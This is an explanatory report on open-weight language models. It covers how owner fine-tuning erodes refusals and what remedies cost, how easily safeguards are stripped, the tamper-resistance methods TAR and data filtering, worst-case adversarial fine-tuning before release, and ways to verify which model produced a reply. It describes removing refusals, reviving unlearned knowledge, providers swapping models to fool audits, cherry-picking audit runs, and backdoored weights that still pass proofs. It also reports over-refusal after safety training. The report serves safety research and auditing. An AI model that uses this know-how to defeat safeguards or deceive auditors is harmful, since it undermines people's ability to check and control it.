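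An owner's real messages are short and informal, and they rarely start with "I cannot" or "I apologize". If safety depends mainly on the first few words of an answer, fine-tuning on these messages might weaken refusals more than fine-tuning on the tidy answers in Alpaca does. The messages also contain the owner's mistakes and opinions. A model trained to write like its owner will probably share many of the owner's views, so an owner who asks it for advice may get their own opinion back and mistake it for a second one. This would be hard to measure as flattery, because the model would agree with its owner even without knowing who was asking. These effects are plausible, but they are still guesses.

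Surveys of shared models can't settle this question. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 public versions of four small models on Hugging Face and chose a few of each to examine. Its selection, by its own description, favours well-documented models. A model that someone trained on their private messages and kept on a laptop would never appear in such a sample.

To get useful evidence, researchers would need volunteers to fine-tune the same base model on their own messages, and would then need to compare each version with the original. They would need to check each version's refusals, its factual accuracy and whether it challenges its owner when the owner is wrong. The last check seems particularly worthwhile because Thinking Machines Lab argues that people who want a model with their own values should train its weights.

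### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into the training data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of the most harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more than 250 therefore made little difference, and the model remained far less safe than before fine-tuning, when the rate was 5.5%.

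Qi, Panda and colleagues got better results by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of an answer. Their method multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a factor

w = 2 ÷ (1 + (p_new ÷ p_old)^β),

where p_old is the probability that the original model gave the token and p_new is its current probability. Training begins with the two equal, so w is 1 and the update is an ordinary one. As training raises the token's probability, w shrinks, and the constant β controls how fast. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2. Once training has doubled a token's probability there, w is 2 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.4, and at ten times the original probability it is only about 0.02. For tokens after the fifth, β is 0.1 and the same tenfold rise leaves w at about 0.89. The model can therefore learn the content of the owner's answers fairly freely while mostly keeping its original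 way of opening them.

This method reduced the harmfulness of Llama 2 trained on chat summaries almost to the original model's level, but made its summaries slightly worse. On maths problems, Llama 2 improved about a quarter less than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, although Gemma gained no less. An owner would also need training software that supports the method.

Changing the training settings is easier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its training on insecure code and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% or more within the first 8 of 40 steps, before its broader behaviour deteriorated. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so for that model they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value instead.

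| Remedy | Model and training data | Harm without it | Harm with it | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 safety examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 31.8% (5.5% before training) | 19.7% | Not measured |
| Limiting the first tokens | Llama 2, chat summaries | 23.4% (1.5% before training) | 3.2% | Score falls from 51.7 to 50.1 |
| Limiting the first tokens | Llama 2, maths problems | 3.3% (1.5% before training) | 2.0% | Accuracy falls from 41.7% to 37.4% |
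| Stopping early | Five open-weight models, insecure code | Significant misalignment | None significant | 7% of the skill on average, 25% at worst |
| Lower learning rate | GPT-4o, insecure code | Misaligned | 76.5% of the misalignment gone | 2.3% of performance |

The rows use different tests, so the remedies can't be ranked by their percentages. Early stopping also looks slightly better in the table than it is. A copy with no significant misalignment may still have some that the test was too small to detect, and it was compared with a model trained on secure code, which may itself have become less safe. The early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

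Zhang and colleagues also had less success with this kind of approach. They tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that behaved better in general while fitting its training data equally well. The two results may be compatible, because a model's loss can keep falling after it has learned the skill the owner wanted. An owner should probably stop training when the model does the job well enough, rather than wait for the loss to level off.

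Another remedy for emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting, changes the training examples by adding an instruction to each one that asks for the bad behaviour, much as the security-course version gave an innocent reason for the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which it cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but suitable prompts could still bring much of it back. The method also requires the owner to know which examples are bad, in which case the owner could delete them instead.

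Further training on good examples is a weaker option. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a damaged model answered a question about a picture by inventing a scene, and the answer scored 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental and stereotyped answer that scored 55.

### Testing again afterwards

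Whichever remedy the owner chooses, they need to test the result so they can reject a bad version, because none of the remedies worked completely in every case. Rejecting a version is easy with LoRA, because the owner can remove BA and get back exactly the model they started with, unless they have merged the adapter and discarded the original file.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a test that an owner could imitate. The test uses 420 harmful requests to check whether the model still refuses, and 350 harmless ones to check whether it refuses too much. It repeats the fine-tuning five times with different random choices, to guard against the kind of instability that Fraser and colleagues found. A language model from a different family judges the answers. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" takes less computation, but it misses refusals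 in fine-tuned models because training changes how the models word them.

Generating 770 answers averaging 200 tokens each, or 154,000 tokens in total, would take about half an hour on Buterin's laptop at 90 tokens a second. The owner should also run the original model on the same requests to see how much fine-tuning changed the score. If the fine-tuned model refuses all 420 harmful requests, the 3/n rule puts its true failure rate on requests of that kind below about 0.7%.

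An owner should add their own questions about accuracy and flattery, because ordinary benchmarks missed the warm models' errors and refusal tests would have missed them too. One simple check is to ask for the same fact twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong belief about it in an unhappy tone, and see whether the answer changes.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model safer

Owners can also use fine-tuning to strengthen a model's safeguards. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama 2 further training on 256 examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% of the time afterwards. On a general test of helpfulness, its win rate against another model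 fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The safer version also lost less of its safety in later fine-tuning on harmless data, so an owner might do this before training on their own examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a related improvement from training in stages. Its models suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as models trained by a standard method, measured between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer.

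Safety training can also make a model refuse so many harmless requests that its owner might soon stop using it. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on requests chosen for their difficulty. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But the model also refused about a third of plainly harmless requests, up from 4.5%, and a smaller model refused about half.

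## Can a developer build safeguards that an owner cannot remove?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but some owners want to remove them. How easily they can do this depends on whether the safeguards are outside the model or in its weights.

Developers of closed models rely heavily on safeguards outside the model. Separate programs screen requests and replies, staff watch for misuse, and the company can close a customer's account. All of this happens on the developer's own systems, so someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of it. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and some owners will want one, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off, as Casper and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on open-weight models.

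The safeguards that come with a downloaded model, such as a trained tendency to refuse, are in its weights. Owners can change those weights, and removing a typical model's refusals now takes little time, money or technical skill.

### How many altered models are there?

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested versions of open-weight models, including ones from Meta and Google, that had their safeguards removed. These models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the FT's story republished in The Irish Times. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the FT that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Google replied that removing safeguards is a known problem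 for all open models, and that it tests its models before releasing them.

WXXI News' NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* found that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) is the most detailed survey, though it has not been peer reviewed. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words that suggest a model has lost its safeguards and found 8,608 repositories (project pages, most of which hold one model). The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that still refuse harmful requests. Sokhansanj also tested a selection of models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or help with crime. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of them and modified models with 74.1% on average. Some modified models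 with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion, so people don't need expensive hardware to run a model that rarely refuses.

These figures show that altered models are easy to find, but not how many people use them or why. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download the same model several times. NPR's examples include a supporter of the Islamic State group who claimed to have used a model to research explosives, and police forces that might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. Because the models run privately, nobody knows which kind of use is more common.

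### Measuring resistance

Casper and colleagues say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a developer can at most make removal difficult and expensive. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the effort needed to remove it by altering the weights. To measure this, researchers train the model further on material related to the harmful ability the safeguard is meant to block. They test the model at intervals and record how many training steps, how much data or how much money it takes for the ability to return.

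In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well for safety after a broad range of strong attacks. The model also has to remain useful, since replacing all its weights with random numbers would make it perfectly safe but useless. They also assume that the attacker can't afford a large part of what the model's original training cost, since someone with that much money could train their own model without safeguards.

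Researchers often measure a model's dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons and attacks, but not the dangerous details themselves. Each has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make a model resistant by simulating attacks while they trained it. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training program attacks the model by fine-tuning it briefly on harmful material, and measures how much harmful ability has come back. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would achieve less. The program tries to minimise

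λ₁ × (harmful ability after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of useful ability),

where the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

The result depends heavily on how the program measures the first term. When the researchers rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's loss, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for being uncertain about the next word of harmful text after the attack worked better, and simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

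They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly with TAR and with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
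| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2, then 64.9 | 28.1, then 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5, then 46.0 | 28.4, then 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 29.5, then 42.2 | 23.6, then 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

In biology, RMU lowered the score by 39.3 points (from 70.5 to 31.2), and the attacks restored 33.7 of them, or 86%. TAR lowered it by 42.4 points, and the attacks restored 7.1, or 17%. But TAR also lowered the model's score in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which is a large loss for an owner who only wants help with a subject like history.

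TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

Later tests cast doubt even on the results on knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that TAR was less reliable against some attacks different from those used in training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other groups then found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

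Other methods of this kind have fared no better. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite studies that used fewer than 100 training examples to reverse attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous material. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers can get past some recent defences without further training. Methods are also hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

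These failures may have a common cause. O'Brien and colleagues argue that further training rarely makes deep changes to a finished model's knowledge. If the knowledge is still there, an attacker only has to make the model use it again, which takes much less training than teaching it from scratch.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of those common in papers on risky biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training text. A more lenient version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. The classifier used less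 than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models still resisted, whereas developers' usual safeguards tend to fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so an owner is unlikely to restore it by accident.

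An attack of 10,000 steps is still small, using about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data. The WMDP project cost more than $200,000, and its material is fairly harmless. Dangerous material should be harder to collect, though nobody has worked out how much of it an attacker would need.

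Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. The researchers had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers. When they supplied the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of the subject prevented this, but none of the defences they tried worked when the model was both trained further and given the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That may be true of a single summary, but it is less convincing if the model can explain and combine dozens of papers that its user doesn't understand.

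Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were not reliably harder to turn toxic, and some were easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns specialised facts from a small number of documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that a model which has never seen dangerous material may also be too "naive" to recognise when someone is misusing it.

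Some evidence also suggests that filtering training data may not keep knowledge out of a model. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025. The model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model that was trained on all of the text. Perhaps half the documents are enough to learn the subject, in which case a filter has to remove nearly all of them. Casper and colleagues say it is also unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need stricter filters. O'Brien's models were small and the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to a model like Kimi K3.

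No safeguard has better evidence behind it than careful selection of training data. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes this selection as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer who expects people to remove a model's safeguards should also test the model without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

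They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to do well in biology using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. For biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

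The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Training for hacking made little difference. Without hints, no version solved any of the harder exercises, which simulate attacks on a computer network. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the risk from models already available, and OpenAI released it.

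A test like this can only show how dangerous the testers managed to make the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Attackers also have more time, since the weights stay public while tools and training methods improve. METR (2025), a research organisation, reviewed the study's methods for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's rules limited it to changes that would take no more than 14 business days.

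Another problem with comparing a new model with those already available is that small increases in danger can add up. If each new open model is 2 points more dangerous than the last, each release looks minor, but ten of them add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute level of danger. They didn't give the rival open models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. If anything, this makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

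The finding that one model was below o3 in August 2025 is also weak evidence about the models people can download now, since the Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI later decided that the study covered gpt-oss-safeguard too, a fine-tuned version of the same models, because it had added no biology or hacking data. That reasoning seems sound for OpenAI's own fine-tuning, but it wouldn't apply to a much more capable base model.

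Despite these weaknesses, a worst-case test is much more informative than a count of refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models were testing comprehensively for risks after safeguards were removed. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any whose risk it considers catastrophic and cannot reduce.

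### What a lasting safeguard would cost the owner

A safeguard that an owner can't remove limits the owner's control of the model. Most owners would never notice a limit on weapons advice. But safeguards also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to read its log of an attack. If every capable open model had also permanently refused to read attack code, Hugging Face would have had no capable model to use for the log.

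The provider of a closed model can make exceptions for customers it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who its users are, so a permanent refusal would apply equally to a criminal and to the person investigating the crime. If the refusal was too broad, the developer could publish a better version, but owners couldn't fix the one they had. The maker of the removal tool objects to this kind of power, and told NPR that a "very small set of entities" currently decides what is acceptable.

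Missing knowledge seems to restrict an owner less than a built-in refusal does. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks two models about a dangerous virus. One has the information but refuses to provide it, even when she supplies the relevant papers. The other was not trained on the subject, but it still follows her instructions and uses her papers to help as well as it can. Every model has gaps in its knowledge, and it is hard to argue that a developer owes its users a model that covers dangerous viruses.

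For a researcher who doesn't have the papers, though, the two models are about equally useless, and missing knowledge may be harder to notice than a refusal because the model may guess and sound confident. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked. Owners would be better off if developers listed the subjects they had filtered, which they could do without publishing the dangerous text.

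The researcher can supply the missing material from her own papers, but so can anyone else who has them. Filtering therefore works best when that material is hard to find or understand. It does little against fraud or harassment, which require no rare knowledge. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out because attackers need largely the same knowledge that Hugging Face needed to investigate the attack. For these harms, the main safeguard a developer can build into the weights is still training the model to refuse, which owners can usually undo.

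## Can an owner prove to others which model is running and what it does?

Because an owner can change a model's weights and remove its safeguards, other people may want evidence of which version the owner is using. Suppose a consultant who runs models on her own machine sends a client a report. She says it was written by an unaltered, tested copy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To check this fully, the client would have to know that the weights were Alibaba's and that the model produced exactly this text, as well as what standing instructions and documents the model had and what the tests found.

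Most of this fits into one equation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the weights, x is everything the model reads (the instructions as well as the documents), r is the random input that helps choose among likely words, y is the reply, and F is the calculation the software performs. The tests need a separate claim, that the same W got a certain score on a certain set of questions.

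### Signed records

The easiest evidence to produce is a signed record, which takes very little work. The consultant computes hashes of the weights, the input and the report, adds the date, and signs the list with a private key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The client can then confirm that the record lists Alibaba's file and this report, but not that the model in that file produced the report. The owner could list the hash of Alibaba's file and run a different model, so the client still has to trust her.

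A signed record stops the owner from changing her account later, especially if she gives someone else a copy when she signs it. If investigators later find that she used another model, they can show that she signed a false statement. The record is therefore more useful for holding her accountable than for verifying what she says, whether or not the law requires her to keep one.

### Running the model again

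Since anyone can download Qwen3-32B, the client could give it the same input and check whether it produces the same report. Outsiders can't do this independently with a closed model. But a model can give different replies to the same request, because the software normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, so the replies ought to be identical.

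A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave one of the larger Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

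The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 comes to 1230, because each sum rounds back down, while 1230 + (4 + 4) comes to 1240. A host processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the software adds numbers. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the host was. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

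Thinking Machines Lab rewrote parts of the software so that the order of addition no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

The consultant probably handles one request at a time, so her own machine should give exactly the same output when she repeats a request. The client's machine may not, because a different graphics processor or software version can round differently. If the client gets the same long report, that is strong evidence for her claim, but a different report could come from either a different model or different rounding.

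One way around this is to accept an approximate match. Solberg describes a method, TOPLOC, in which the provider records a compressed summary of the model's activations, and someone with the weights checks whether the claimed model produces similar activations. Like any check that repeats the computation, this requires the client to have the consultant's input and a machine that can run the model.

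### Testing a service by its replies

If the consultant lets the client send requests to her model, the client can compare its replies with those of a genuine copy. Gao and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2024, which Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe and evaluate. It calculates

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are replies from the service, b and b′ are replies from the genuine model, E means the average, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the service runs the genuine model, its replies match the genuine ones about as often as they match each other, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a value chance alone could produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates.

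Cai and colleagues tried this test against ways a provider might cheat. When the provider swapped one of the smaller models for a compressed version, the test usually caught it only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either, because the provider can instruct it to give another name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

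A newer test does considerably better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each token of a reply is. For each reply it computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise at the t-th token, Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect there on average, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. Replies from the genuine model should mostly have a z near 0. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all their replies together, so the test first adjusts one temperature for the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still have a z above 3.

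An audit takes 200 requests, less than 16 cents in charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao's, never succeeded in the main comparisons. But *API-TAIL* failed badly in one case, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served by the model's developer. When the requests used the provider's default settings and allowed replies of up to 400 tokens, the test almost never detected a substitution of one reply in ten, and it detected one in four only 7% of the time. With fixed settings and replies of at most 30 tokens, it detected one in ten 42% of the time and one in four 78% of the time.

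These tests look for providers who save money by using a cheaper model. They would be unlikely to catch a backdoored copy of Qwen3-32B. They also assess a service over many replies, so a good result is only indirect evidence about who or what wrote one particular report.

### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its source

If the consultant has fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, its hash no longer matches Alibaba's, and she may want to show where her model came from. Someone with both files can subtract one set of weights from the other. If she used the LoRA method with rank 16 and merged the result, the difference in each layer is close to a matrix of rank 16, whereas the difference between two unrelated models would have a rank in the thousands. Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank in this way, but the weights usually stay far closer to the original's than to those of an unrelated model.

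Without the files, an outsider has to look for a fingerprint, a trait that persists through later training. Writing style is one candidate. Cai and colleagues cite classifiers that could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. But a model can acquire another's style by training on its replies, so similar writing doesn't prove shared weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists fingerprints and public registries of models' origins among possible safeguards. A registry would help only if owners filled it in honestly or somebody checked the entries.

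Knowing which model another was made from is also little evidence that it is safe, because every model on Hugging Face that has had its refusals removed was made from a reputable one.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or change. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. The signed hash is called an attestation. The client checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of a program whose code is public.

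*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to safety tests. The auditor sends encrypted test questions and test code to an enclave, and the model's provider sends the encrypted weights. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score with a signed statement linking it to hashes of the model, the code and the questions. Later, a user can send a prompt to an enclave that loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. The reply comes with another signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the score. These statements would support nearly everything the consultant told her client.

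Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At those speeds, a 3,000-token report would take 27 minutes instead of 15 seconds. The price per 100,000 tokens was 48 times as high, at $5.80 compared with $0.12. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the graphics processor with a CPU that isn't using an enclave. They expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves, such as NVIDIA's H100.

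The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware so that people can choose which one to trust. This makes results harder to fake, but a breach of any one enclave could then leak the weights or the questions. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to defeat the protection by tampering with the hardware.

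The consultant has that access all day, and it is her claim that the client wants to check. An enclave in a data centre run by someone else would be more convincing than one on her desk, but to use it she would have to give up some of the physical possession that made her an owner.

### Proofs of the computation itself

A cryptographic proof does away with the need to trust a chip. The owner's computer produces a proof file along with the reply, and the client runs a program that accepts or rejects it. It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it, but matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how this is possible. Suppose someone claims that

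[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50],

where semicolons separate the rows. Call the three matrices A, B and C. The checker picks a random vector, say v = (1, 2), and works out Bv = (17, 23) and then A(Bv) = (63, 143). Cv is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the last entry of C were 51, Cv would be (63, 145) and the claim would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications and the check about 50 million. A wrong answer could still pass by luck, but if the checker draws v from a large enough range of numbers, that is extremely unlikely.

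Sable uses similar but more elaborate checks that also cover steps other than multiplication. The client needs only a short commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, rather than the weights themselves. The random numbers come from hashing earlier parts of the proof, so the owner can't choose them.

On a graphics processor with 96 GB of memory, Sable took 122 seconds to prove a prompt and reply totalling 4,096 tokens from Qwen3-32B. Proving took 53 times as long as running the model in this test, which used a very long prompt and a 16-token reply. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour that Solberg uses, the proof would cost about 8 cents. The proof is 165 MiB, and checking it takes 27 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

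Other systems prove less at a time or take longer. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, and *Maverick* (2026) quotes FlashProve's time for proving a single token. zkLLM is the best-known system from 2024. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, without a graphics processor.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Hardware | Proving time |
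|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply | One 96 GB graphics processor | 122 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | One H100 | 59 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 32 threads on ordinary processors | 526 seconds |

Progress on proofs of this kind has been fast. In November 2025, *DiFR* called them impractical for real services, citing one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

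The systems also differ in how much their proofs reveal. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a claim is true. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct a model's weights. That would matter if the consultant had fine-tuned the model on private files, but not if the weights were already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per proof. Solberg points out that a reply the provider has cut short would still pass as a shorter reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's project, aims to hide the weights and any secret instructions while letting providers use their ordinary software. It took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

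### The model in the proof may not be the model in the tests

An exact proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the usual rounded numbers with integers. The order of addition then no longer affects the answer, but the change also alters the model. On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen3-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 82.4% of the time. It scored 92.2% on school maths problems, compared with 93.9% for the original, and 80.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 81.8% for the original.

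These losses are small, but the consultant said that her model was unaltered and tested. With Sable, she could prove that the integer version wrote the report. Any safety tests on Alibaba's original would be evidence about a slightly different model, so she would have to run them again on the integer version.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Clients who don't need a full proof have quicker options. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate numbers, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the ones along a path through the network. The client can check them in 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a reply from a 7-billion-parameter model. This spot check can miss errors outside that path.

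*Maverick* has the client check the server's work as the reply arrives, which adds no work for the server. The client stores only 3.3 GB for Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB. The method seems better suited to a client who is taking part at the time than to a court that wants evidence a year later.

Proving how somebody trained a model is harder than proving one reply. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample, on models with up to 13 billion parameters, plus about two more minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. Even a modest fine-tuning run uses far more than 512 tokens. For now, a consultant who says she fine-tuned a model only on harmless documents will probably have to show the documents or ask people to believe her.

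### What a valid proof leaves open

All of these methods give evidence about which computation took place, and a harmful computation can have a valid proof. If W contains a backdoor, the proof will confirm that the model with the backdoor wrote the reply. If the proof covers a safety test, it confirms the score, but the client still has to decide how much the score means, given the limits of such tests.

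An owner can also leave runs out. The consultant could have the model write 20 reports and send the client the one that best suits her, with a genuine proof attached. She could do the same with tests. Suppose that a bad model has a 10% chance of passing an audit that picks its questions at random. The chance that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88,

or 88%, and her statement that the model passed would be true.

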